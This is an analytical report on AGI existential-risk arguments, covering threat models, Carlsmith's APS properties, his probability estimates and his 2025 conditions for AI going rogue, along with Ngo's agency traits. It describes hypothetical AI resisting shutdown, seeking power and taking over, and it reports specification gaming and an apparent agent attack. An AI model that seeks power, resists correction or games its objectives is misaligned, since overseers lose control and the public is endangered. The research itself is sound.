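# Which qualities make an intelligent agent dangerous, and why arguments about AGI risk need to say

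## The risk argument and the demand to say what makes an agent dangerous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and people disagree about whether any existing system meets one. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They usually begin by claiming that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and infer that a machine more intelligent than humans might come to dominate them.

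The word "intelligence" covers skill at a task, planning, the steady pursuit of a goal, knowledge of how things work, and sometimes access to the means of acting in the world. These do not always occur together. Believers in AGI risk have asked as often as sceptics which of these qualities make an agent dangerous, and how much of each it takes.

### The basic argument

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote out a careful version of the case in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a page on the wiki of a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. In compressed form it has four steps:

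1. People will at some point build AI systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, and substantially better at some.
2. At least some of those systems will pursue goals: they will systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others.
3. The outcomes those systems prefer will probably be about as bad, from a human point of view, as extinction.
4. Such systems will gain enough control over the future to get what they prefer, or at least to take the future out of human hands.

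The conclusion is that catastrophe follows by default, which here means if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

Step 2 is about agents, systems that choose actions based on what those actions will bring about. Agents differ in goal-directedness, the degree to which they keep steering towards an outcome when circumstances change or obstacles arise. Grace and her co-authors expect some systems to be goal-directed because firms will pay for such systems and because training may produce goal pursuit that nobody intended. They also mention coherence arguments. The idea is roughly that an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent, which would make it more goal-directed.

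People who argue that the goals will be bad point out that nobody can write down the goals of any person or group, and that even if someone could, nobody has a procedure for giving a powerful system a specific goal. A useful goal can also be a terrible one. An AI system whose only aim was to raise a company's revenue might be very valuable to that company for a time, while it gathered money and power, ignored ethics, and obeyed only the laws it could not yet break profitably.

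The risk argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate ones. The revenue system, for example, earns nothing once someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to get more money and computers, since both would help it. A system with the goal of proving theorems would have the same reasons. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces, the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined this thesis with two others. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The other is that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it shape the future by itself. Bostrom noted that humans consist of useful resources and depend on many more, so the outcome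 could easily be their quick extinction.

Instrumental convergence concerns what a goal gives a system reason to do. Whether a particular system acts on that reason depends on whether it can represent how the action would serve its goal, whether it has any means of acting, and how strongly it pursues the goal relative to everything else that shapes its behaviour.

In the argument's last step, an AI system might destroy humanity rapidly, either because it could already design very powerful technologies or because it gained that ability by improving itself. Or AI systems might gradually gather power and resources, since greater intelligence would let them win more of both than humans do. Grace and her co-authors call the whole argument suggestive but not watertight. They think each premise has a substantial probability of being true, so the conclusion has a non-negligible one.

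### Where the meaning of "intelligence" shifts

The risk argument begins with performance on tasks and ends with victory in a contest for power, often using a single word, such as "intelligent", for both. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a background picture in which "intelligent agency" is an extremely powerful force. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on OpenAI's governance team, on the key concern that people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human ones. Neither formulation is wrong, but a reader who accepts "much more intelligent" in the sense of better at tasks can end up also granting "able to take over".

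An agent can have superhuman skill, plan and pursue a fixed goal without being dangerous. A chess engine plays better than any human. It plans by looking ahead and picking the move with the best prospects, and it pursues victory against an opponent who is trying to stop it. By the definitions above it is an agent, and within the game a strongly goal-directed one. But it models only the board, not its own power switch, so it lacks strategic awareness, which is a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve. Its affordances (the actions open to a system, including tools, network access, money and human helpers) are also limited to legal moves. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* gives chess as an example of a "grand challenge" that AI met with far less generality than people had expected it to need.

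Suppose a language model answers questions and does nothing in between. It may know a lot about banks, armies and computer networks, and it may produce a good plan to seize power if someone asks for one. That is a capability, something a system can do when it tries. The four steps also require a propensity, a tendency to do such things, but a system that stops after each answer doesn't pursue any goal for longer than the answer takes.

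This offers little reassurance, because a developer can run the same model in a loop, connect it to a browser and a bank account, and instruct it to continue until the job is done. These changes add nothing to the model's knowledge, but they expand its affordances and probably make it more goal-directed. A person could also carry out the plan. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, emphasizes this possibility in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He is concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which he defines as a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks the main question is how much power an ASI confers, on its user or on itself, because a perfectly obedient one could do great damage on behalf of a doomsday cult. If he is right, a catastrophe does not require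 the machine to be goal-directed, though a machine takeover does.

Large companies are a difficult case for the argument. They outperform any single person at most of what they do. They pursue profit for decades through changes of staff and law, they understand politics, and they have money, lawyers and thousands of helpers. Their aims sometimes conflict with the public's. Grace and her co-authors list it as an open problem that their argument appears to apply to corporations, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. One plausible answer is that companies think at human speed and consist of people, who can refuse, leak or quit, and who would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. This may well be correct, but it attributes the danger to speed and to not needing human cooperation, neither of which appears in the argument's four steps.

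How strongly an agent has a dangerous quality matters as much as which qualities it has. Grace and her co-authors say that whether the risk argument succeeds is a quantitative question. A horse, for example, has aims of its own, but they are weak, and it is plausibly worth much more to its owner than a horse that zealously optimised for something. Market demand for goal-directed machines might likewise be for machines with weak goals. Grace and her co-authors also ask how far machines could exceed human performance. No machine can outplay a competent human at noughts and crosses, and nobody knows where the ceiling lies for the tasks that would decide a struggle for power. The humans in the comparison would also have the best available technology, including other AI systems.

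### Who asked for precision

Ben Garfinkel made the complaint from inside the field, as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a podcast interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He supported the expansion of AI safety work but thought that the classic risk arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers depended on them. He wanted a "picture of the risk...grounded in reality", a phrase that Steven Byrnes quoted in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) before offering his own. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply to one of Garfinkel's talks, agreed that the case needed clarifying and strengthening, and added that it had no good critics. Sceptics in machine learning such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the case so obviously misguided that they saw no point in engaging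 with it at length.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, whom 80,000 Hours later introduced as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, asked researchers to state their threat models, which is one form an answer could take. A threat model combines a development model, which describes how people get to AGI, with a risk model, which describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. According to the talk's announcement, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, one can use a threat model to judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes the scenario the model describes.

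Shah insisted that the development model and the risk model use the same notion of AGI. In one familiar story, AGI is a utility maximiser, a system that picks whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure of value. The risk model is clear, because such a system would make plans that include power, survival and resources. But the story has no development model, so Shah could not say how likely it was that AGI would fit the description. In another story, AGI arises from large neural networks trained on text or on games. This story has a plausible development model but no risk model, so he could not say what would make the systems safe. Combining the development model from the network story with the risk model from the maximiser story produces an argument that sounds complete but switches between two notions of AGI.

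In Shah's own version of the argument, neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. When something in the world changes, such as the start of a pandemic, the system adapts through general reasoning. It continues to have a large effect on the world but no longer does what people want. This version is consistent because it describes the same system throughout. Shah conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model, and his slides define AGI only as a "powerful AI system", deliberately leaving the level of power vague.

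Others have since tried to say what makes an agent dangerous. *Threat Model Literature Review*, from November 2022, sorted existing threat models into categories, and *Threat Models (AI)*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, lists dozens more. One entry, from November 2025, is titled *A Call for Better Risk Modelling*, so not everyone considers the question settled. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) reported that in her safety job at Google DeepMind she often has to explain to executives what the threat models are.

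Victoria Krakovna, also a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, advises people to speak of "capabilities" or "competence" rather than "intelligence" when they discuss catastrophic risk. She warns that listeners define "intelligence" differently, associate it with consciousness, or dismiss the subject by arguing that nobody can define it. The capabilities she means include long-term planning, modelling the world, scientific research, manipulation and deception. A system could acquire these separately, but she expects them to grow together, for example as developers build larger systems.

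This advice is good but incomplete. It removes consciousness, which none of the four steps requires, and raises a fair question that the word "intelligence" tends to obscure, which is why anyone would build a machine that is good at deception. One answer is that deception could arise as a by-product of general competence if capabilities grow together, as Krakovna expects, and that expectation can be tested empirically. But a chess engine is also highly capable, and an argument can shift from "capable" of performing tasks to "capable" of takeover, just as it can with "intelligent". A list of capabilities also leaves out propensity.

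One review suggests that the academic literature has mostly not met these requests. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, analysed 81. AGI was "notoriously ill-defined" in these papers. Many authors tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and tended to assume that machines would attain these states. Others relied on machine victories in games such as chess and Go, which critics of benchmarks have called weak evidence of general ability. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

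One of the better definitions the reviewers quote comes from the philosopher Leonard Dung, who writes that the systems would presumably need to surpass humans in some strategically important domains, such as planning, persuasion, hacking or science, and be notably competent in many. This definition names properties but doesn't specify how many domains, or by how much. On the company case, Leggett holds in another paper in the collection that people have already created a corporate market machine that manipulates individuals better than any human could, which he calls a "superintelligence".

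Bareis and colleagues openly criticize the existential-risk debate. Their review covered only indexed journals, so it left out the books, reports and forum posts where much of the argument takes place. In an April 2023 comment, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. The review is decent evidence that the journal literature is vague, but it can't show whether the most careful authors are vague too, because several of them did not publish in journals.

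### Five requirements

In this report, a "specification of danger" is a statement of which properties make an AI system able and likely to cause a catastrophe, and to what degree each is needed. None of the people above offers a complete test of what such a statement should contain. The following list draws together their complaints and the test cases.

1. It names the properties. "Intelligence" will not do, and neither will "capability" on its own, because both fit the chess engine.
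2. It gives the degree of each property, at least roughly. The horse and the zealous optimiser both have goals.
3. It states whether the properties are necessary or sufficient, singly or together.
4. It describes the route from the properties to the harm, with one notion of the system throughout and with the affordances included. The company shows why: something about its situation blocks the route.
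5. It provides a way to measure the properties in a real system, so that two people who disagree could run a test and one of them could lose.

People skip the third requirement most easily, and it has large practical consequences. A developer who shows that a system lacks a property necessary for catastrophe has good reason to be calm, but if the property is only part of one sufficient set, its absence proves very little. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* gives sufficient conditions. It argues from six assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term towards a goal in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. Even if the derivation is sound, it doesn't apply to a system that violates one of the six, and that system might still be dangerous for some other reason.

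### The case against asking

There may be no single set of properties that makes an agent dangerous. Grace and her co-authors allow that AI could destroy humanity quickly if a system were radically more capable than humanity in general, but also if it were only slightly more intelligent in certain respects and could reach some highly destructive technology. Nielsen's list of possible catastrophes includes easily built nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and the large-scale compromise of computer security, which call for quite different skills. Naming a single dangerous property may therefore give false comfort about systems that lack it but have another. This is a strong objection to a single list of necessary properties, but it leaves room for several lists, each sufficient by itself. Safety is then harder to establish than danger, because a developer would have to rule out every list,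 including those that nobody has written yet.

Nielsen has a further worry, which is that a superior opponent's moves are by definition hard to foresee. An ASI would perceive possibilities that people do not, and any path to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to discover. Sceptics want a detailed scenario, and every scenario they get will look either beatable or like bad science fiction. He counts this among three "persuasion paradoxes". (Another is that a sufficiently strong argument for the risk would probably change what people do and so avert it.)

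A spectator who cannot predict a strong chess engine's next move can still predict that it will win, because the spectator knows its record. So it is unreasonable to demand a move-by-move account of how an AI would defeat humanity, but still reasonable to ask which measurable properties would let it win. Chess also has conditions that make the winner easier to predict. There is enough room for skill to affect the outcome, both sides start with equal forces, and there are thousands of past games to learn from. An engine that starts without most of its pieces can lose to a modest player. In a contest between AI systems and humanity, nobody knows how much room there is for skill to matter, the starting forces are very unequal, and there is no record. Grace and her co-authors make a related point when they say they do not know why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh every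 difference in other resources. Anyone who forecasts the winner without the moves has to say something about how much skill can matter, what each side starts with, and how far intelligence can make up for a lack of other resources.

The most direct way to prove the risk is to describe a concrete path to extinction, but people are, as Nielsen puts it, "naturally and wisely" hesitant to work out or share such paths. That is a good reason to withhold some details, although outsiders cannot check a test for dangerous biological knowledge if they may not see the questions. It is a weaker reason to withhold a specification of what makes an agent dangerous. Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. He recalls that Szilard and Einstein went to President Roosevelt with claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to a runaway process and explosive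 force, not just an intuition about nuclear weapons. Nobody had a working bomb design in 1939, but they could still state the dangerous property and the mechanism.

Ngo's reservation is milder. In the same 2023 comment, he agreed that researchers should have clarified their arguments in more formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought that most people who found it credible would then agree to prioritize investigating it. He is probably right for that purpose. But a specification need not be a formal model, and someone who must decide whether a particular system may run with particular tools needs more than a credible hypothesis.

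Shah's later practice suggests a way to narrow the task. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he explains that his team usually works with a horizon of three months to five years rather than trying to forecast every problem arbitrarily far ahead. A team that plans this way needs to explain what would make the systems its own company will build in that period dangerous, not every possible mind, and it can test its guesses against existing models.

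## Carlsmith's three properties: advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, drew up a list of dangerous qualities that he called "advanced agent properties". He paired abilities with the safety problems they create, so that developers could solve each problem before a system first acquired the ability. He did not look for necessary and sufficient conditions, because he thought an AI system could become powerful in several ways. If a system improves quickly as people give it more hardware, for example, it may soon face situations that nobody tested, so its makers need safety measures that will still work after the improvement. If it searches a rich space of options, it will consider plans that no human has thought of, so nobody can list the bad ones in advance.

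Yudkowsky's worked example is an AI system that resists being switched off. He thought this becomes a real problem once a system has both big-picture strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism. Strategic awareness here means roughly grasping that there is a large world outside, that the programmers can change the system's goals, and that what it achieves later depends on its continuing to run with its current goals. Cross-domain consequentialism is the ability to work backwards from a result through steps that belong to different fields. To get Z, the system notices that W causes X, X causes Y and Y causes Z, so it starts with W, even though each step takes a different body of knowledge. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study the other's work and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky put chess programs in the same class as these animals.

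Planning and strategic awareness each add little danger without the other. A system with strategic awareness alone could know that someone is about to switch it off but be unable to plan a response. A system that plans well across domains but has no concept of its programmers would have no reason to include the switch in its plans.

Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Unlike Yudkowsky's list, it contains an argument that leads from an agent's properties to a catastrophe, and it gives odds. Carlsmith credited Yudkowsky with a concept closely related to his own "strategic awareness".

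### The three definitions

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" loosely, for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that very little rests on the word. He also finds the familiar comparison between humans and other animals suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in their hands. So he states the danger in terms of three properties:

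- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: the system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

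Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The capability condition is weaker than most definitions of AGI, since a system could meet it by excelling at hacking and persuasion even if it failed at many other tasks. Many smaller systems working together could also meet it.

Carlsmith counts a system as a strategically aware planner if treating it as one gives the right predictions, whatever algorithm it runs. A neural network can therefore qualify even if a sceptic doubts that it really plans. Carlsmith points out that people also dispute whether humans really choose actions by consulting a model of the world and ranking outcomes, but humans do something close enough to this for others to predict them by assuming it. For example, someone who wants to travel from New York to San Francisco will probably buy a ticket.

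Carlsmith's definition of planning is broad. It does not require a system to maximise a utility function, to modify itself, or to have simple, long-term or constant objectives. A system can therefore meet the definition without persistent goals, although whether its goals persist affects what it is likely to do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request counts only if it wrote the plan to achieve some objective.

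Carlsmith tests for strategic awareness by asking whether a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails this test for the same reason a chess engine does. A language model may predict both outcomes well and still lack strategic awareness, because it must also use that knowledge when it plans.

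### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith then asks how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He splits the question into six premises and gives each a credence (a subjective probability), assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
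| 3. APS systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

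His doubts about premise 2 come mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the valuable work without planning strategically. On premise 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that is. Smaller failures may give warning before premise 4 comes true. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than all of humanity permanently losing control.

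In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not attach new credences to the separate premises.

Carlsmith treats the 5% as unstable. When he gave every premise a low probability and then a high one, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The method may also bias the estimate downward, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product. He tried a version with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%, but he was already used to thinking about the six and didn't claim that the check was worth much. The product is also a lower bound on the risk, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

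The meaning of "strategic awareness" affects the number too. Suppose a strict reader thinks a system has it only if it understands power well enough to hold on to it against a hostile government, and therefore lowers the first credence from 65% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the product falls to 2.4%. A looser reader, satisfied by any capable planner that takes its own off switch into account, may think that APS systems already exist. Setting the first credence to 100% gives 7.9%. (Carlsmith's own move to over 10% therefore can't come from the first premise alone, even with the percentage point or two he would add for scenarios outside the six premises.)

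The other credences would also change, however, because each assumes the premises before it. The loose reader counts weaker systems, which are less likely to disempower everybody, and might cut the fifth credence from 40% to 25%, which lowers the product to 4.9%. The strict reader counts only formidable systems and might raise the fifth credence to 65%, which gives 3.9%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the choice of definition matters less than it first appears, as long as a reader sticks to one. Someone who applies the loose definition to premise 1 (100%) and the strict one to premise 5 (65%) gets 12.8%, more than either consistent reader. This is the same kind of switch that Shah warned about between development models and risk models.

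### What the evidence showed in 2023

Experiments bear most directly on premises 3 and 4, which concern how AI systems come to have bad objectives and whether they seek power as a result. Hadshar (2023) collected the available evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She read the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, but no sceptics. She concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive.

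Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without producing the result its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled without finishing the race, crashing and catching fire, because circling earned more points. A healthcare system deployed in 2019 used patients' predicted future costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. Another experiment in her review found that when the stated goal was wrong, more capable agents strayed further from the intended one, sometimes very suddenly. None of the cases was catastrophic, and Hadshar thought it unclear whether specification gaming would ever be extreme enough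 to threaten humanity.

The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but leads to different behavior later. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found no real-world harm of this kind, and nobody could look inside such systems to confirm that they had learned a goal at all.

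She judged that power-seeking itself had relatively strong theoretical support but weak empirical support. Language models sometimes said they were willing to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but they may have been repeating the kind of text they were trained on. Some simple agents sought power in toy environments, but she knew of no convincing example from the real world.

That last finding is now out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face the month before, so anyone who still says there are no real-world examples has to argue that this one does not count. One explanation for the missing evidence is also less convincing now. Krakovna, one of the interviewees, suspected that the systems of 2023 were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, and another interviewee said they could not yet reason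 abstractly enough. Carlsmith, who in 2021 thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, wrote in 2025 that AI agents already met many of the conditions for power-seeking, though this was his judgement rather than a measurement. Hadshar's uncertainty about how far specification gaming will scale is still justified, because a serious incident is not evidence that humans would lose control permanently.

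### Having power and pursuing it

Hadshar's confidence in the theory rested partly on mathematical results. Turner and colleagues had proved that, for most possible reward functions, an agent does best by keeping a range of options open. Their proof applies to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not establish the kind of instrumental convergence the risk argument needs.

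In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. The first is that power, resources and technology would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. The second is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The first can be true without the second. A billion dollars would help Gallow with most of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. A prediction about what AI systems will do needs the second claim, but people who say that a system "will be incentivised" to gain power often prove only the first and assume the second.

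Gallow uses decision theory to test the claim about pursuit. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. A function *D* gives every possible world *W* a number, which is higher the better *W* satisfies Sia's desires. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of *D(W)* over all worlds, each weighted by its probability if Sia chooses *A*. Gallow then draws *D* at random. He counts an act as convergent in a weak sense if, out of *n* available acts, it has a better than 1/*n* chance of being Sia's best choice.

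Most of the goals on Bostrom's list fail even this test. Sia is no more likely than not to seek resources, better technology or its own survival. Gallow does find three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. To illustrate the third, suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take each day's prize or wait. If Sia's desires are random, the first prize is the one it most wants only one time in five, so it waits on the first day four times out of five.

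The bias towards options that lead to more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent protect itself, though it resembles Turner's result and seems like a preference for power. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Roulette therefore leads to more choices, so the bias favours it.

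Later work disputes one of the three biases. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

Gallow's result is a good reply to anyone who argues that a superintelligence will probably want power because nobody knows what it will want, but it doesn't settle whether Carlsmith is right, because developers do not draw desires at random. They train systems on long projects that need money, computers and access, and such training could produce goals for which power is worth its downsides, or goals for which it isn't. Gallow accepts that only empirical work on what future systems will want can answer this. His argument is also weaker where seeking power has few downsides. He replies that a downside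 is just something an agent doesn't want, so assuming there are few of them means assuming something about the agent's desires. That is right about effort and scruples, but a system that is almost certain to succeed has little reason to worry about failure, whatever it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may have little predictive value, because nobody can always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

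### The conditions Carlsmith added in 2025

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith concedes that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now separates three groups of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended.

The agency conditions expand on planning and strategic awareness. The system must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must be coherent enough to carry out the plan later without abandoning it for other priorities. Its search must also include a rogue plan, which may not happen even if the system fully understands how power works.

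The motivation conditions are new. The system must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power, but it may not have time to steal and use it.

The incentive conditions cover the ground that Gallow had found empty. Carlsmith compares the system's best rogue option with its best alternative and names four things that decide between them: how much it values the power it would gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there (inhibition), how much it dislikes a failed attempt (failure aversion), and how content it is with the alternative (satisfaction). One can compress this into an inequality. If *p* is the system's estimate of its chance of success, going rogue is rational when

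*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who has a 50% chance of successfully hacking her company's payment system and fleeing with $10 million. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values the money at 100 and keeping her job at 20, and that her aversion is 30 to lying and stealing and 60 to failure. The expected value of attempting the theft is 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than 20, so she stays honest. If her chance of success rises to 90%, the expected value rises to 57 and theft becomes rational, even though her attitudes haven't changed.

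The same arithmetic explains why Bostrom's version of the argument seemed to need so few assumptions. He had in mind a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. If takeover is nearly certain to succeed, the system's aversion to failure no longer matters. If there are many routes to takeover, the system can probably find one that violates few of its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for a world it controls, over the best it could get otherwise, is then enough to motivate takeover. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast. He doesn't think it obvious, since many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use some of them to guard the strongest.

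Developers can therefore work on both sides of the inequality, by shaping what a system wants and what it is able to do. Societies prevent theft in the same two ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Carlsmith expects the agency and motivation conditions to hold by default, because companies want AI systems that can run long projects. He is much less sure about the incentive conditions, even for a superintelligence.

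### How the proposal meets the five requirements

Carlsmith names the properties clearly, and they rule out the chess engine, which lacks strategic awareness and whose one skill doesn't give anyone much power. The best part of the proposal is its explanation of how the properties lead to harm. A power-seeking system would work against attempts to correct it, whereas a leaking reactor does not try to evade the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith therefore expects malfunctions other than power-seeking to stay within the power a system already has. His answer to the case of the large company is that human abilities constrain it and human values guide it.

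The 2021 definition, though, deliberately leaves out affordances, the actions open to a system, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify as APS. The 2025 framework fixes this, because a system's affordances help determine *p* and how hard it is to get there.

Carlsmith specifies the required degree of some properties more precisely than others. He sets the bar for capability at the level of the best humans and for strategic awareness at roughly human level, but he does not say which tasks a system must excel at, or how many. He gives no scale for planning, so the horse and the zealous optimiser fall into the same class. Ambition, inhibition and time horizon would separate them, but nobody has properly quantified these.

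Carlsmith is unusually candid about the third requirement. His capability condition is closer to being necessary for danger than sufficient, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. Even the full APS definition is not necessary, since he allows that systems outside it might seek power. He also sets aside catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, or that involve no agent. The definition is not sufficient either, because his argument still needs premises 3 to 5. Showing that a system was not APS would give a developer some reassurance about one kind of takeover.

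The proposal is weakest on measurement. Carlsmith says he does not assume that people can easily tell whether a system plans in his sense, and that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Asking a model the two questions about computing power and the off switch tests only its knowledge. His "close enough to predict" standard suggests a better experiment. Researchers could give a system the same task many times, varying only whether someone is about to switch it off and whether that would stop it from finishing. A believer and a sceptic would bet beforehand on when it will interfere with the shutdown. A clear result would show whether strategic awareness guided the system's behaviour in that setting. It would not show what the same system would do if it had much more to gain and a much better chance of gaining it, which is the case the 5% estimate concerns.

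## Ngo's traits of a goal-directed agent, and whether capable systems will have them

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires planning but gives no scale for it. Ngo's 2020 essay on goals and agency came closer to providing one. He argued that power is useful for many goals, but that an agent will pursue it dangerously only if its goals are large enough to benefit from power and it follows the reasoning for seeking power even to extreme conclusions.

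He also distinguished the goals a system has from the job that its designers, or evolution, selected it to do. Insects maintain elaborate societies without understanding them. A program could trade shares brilliantly, and gather a lot of power for its owner, without understanding how its trades affect society. To explain what it takes for a system to have goals of its own, Ngo listed six traits. Each is illustrated here by an imaginary system that lacks it but has plenty of the other five.

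- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Imagine an AI that runs a fleet of mining robots for decades and meets every setback with a new plan, but whose model of the world has no entry for the computer it runs on. It would protect the robots and do nothing to protect itself.
- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. An investment system might care about its fund's value in fifty years and adapt to every crash, yet only ever compare single trades from an approved list. Lobbying for a change in the law would never come up.
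- *Consequentialism*: it picks a plan by the value of the outcome. A planner in a government department might foresee the effects of every policy a century ahead, discard any that would ever break a rule, and then choose the one with the most precedent behind it.
- *Scale*: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice. A warehouse manager might plan thousands of moves ahead and handle any breakdown, but be indifferent to everything outside the building and everything after tonight's closing time.
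- *Coherence*: the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. A system that drew up a superb ten-year plan every morning, each for a different purpose, would spend Tuesday dismantling what it built on Monday.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans as circumstances change. A system could devise an excellent plan for a dam and keep pouring concrete after the river has moved.

The traits aren't fully independent. The department's planner has scale only because its rules refer to distant effects, and a system without consequentialism would often lack scale too. Still, the list explains why the horse and the zealous optimiser should be classified differently, since a horse has some coherence and flexibility but very little planning or scale.

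Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum, but he gives no units and doesn't say how much of each is enough. He doesn't claim that the six traits are necessary or sufficient for danger. A system with all of them might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people. Another system with few of them might seek power because it values power for its own sake, and people might give power to a third that never sought it. A group can also have the traits when its members lack them, so inspecting each AI system in a large organisation separately could miss that the group is a goal-directed agent.

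### Why intelligence might come without agency

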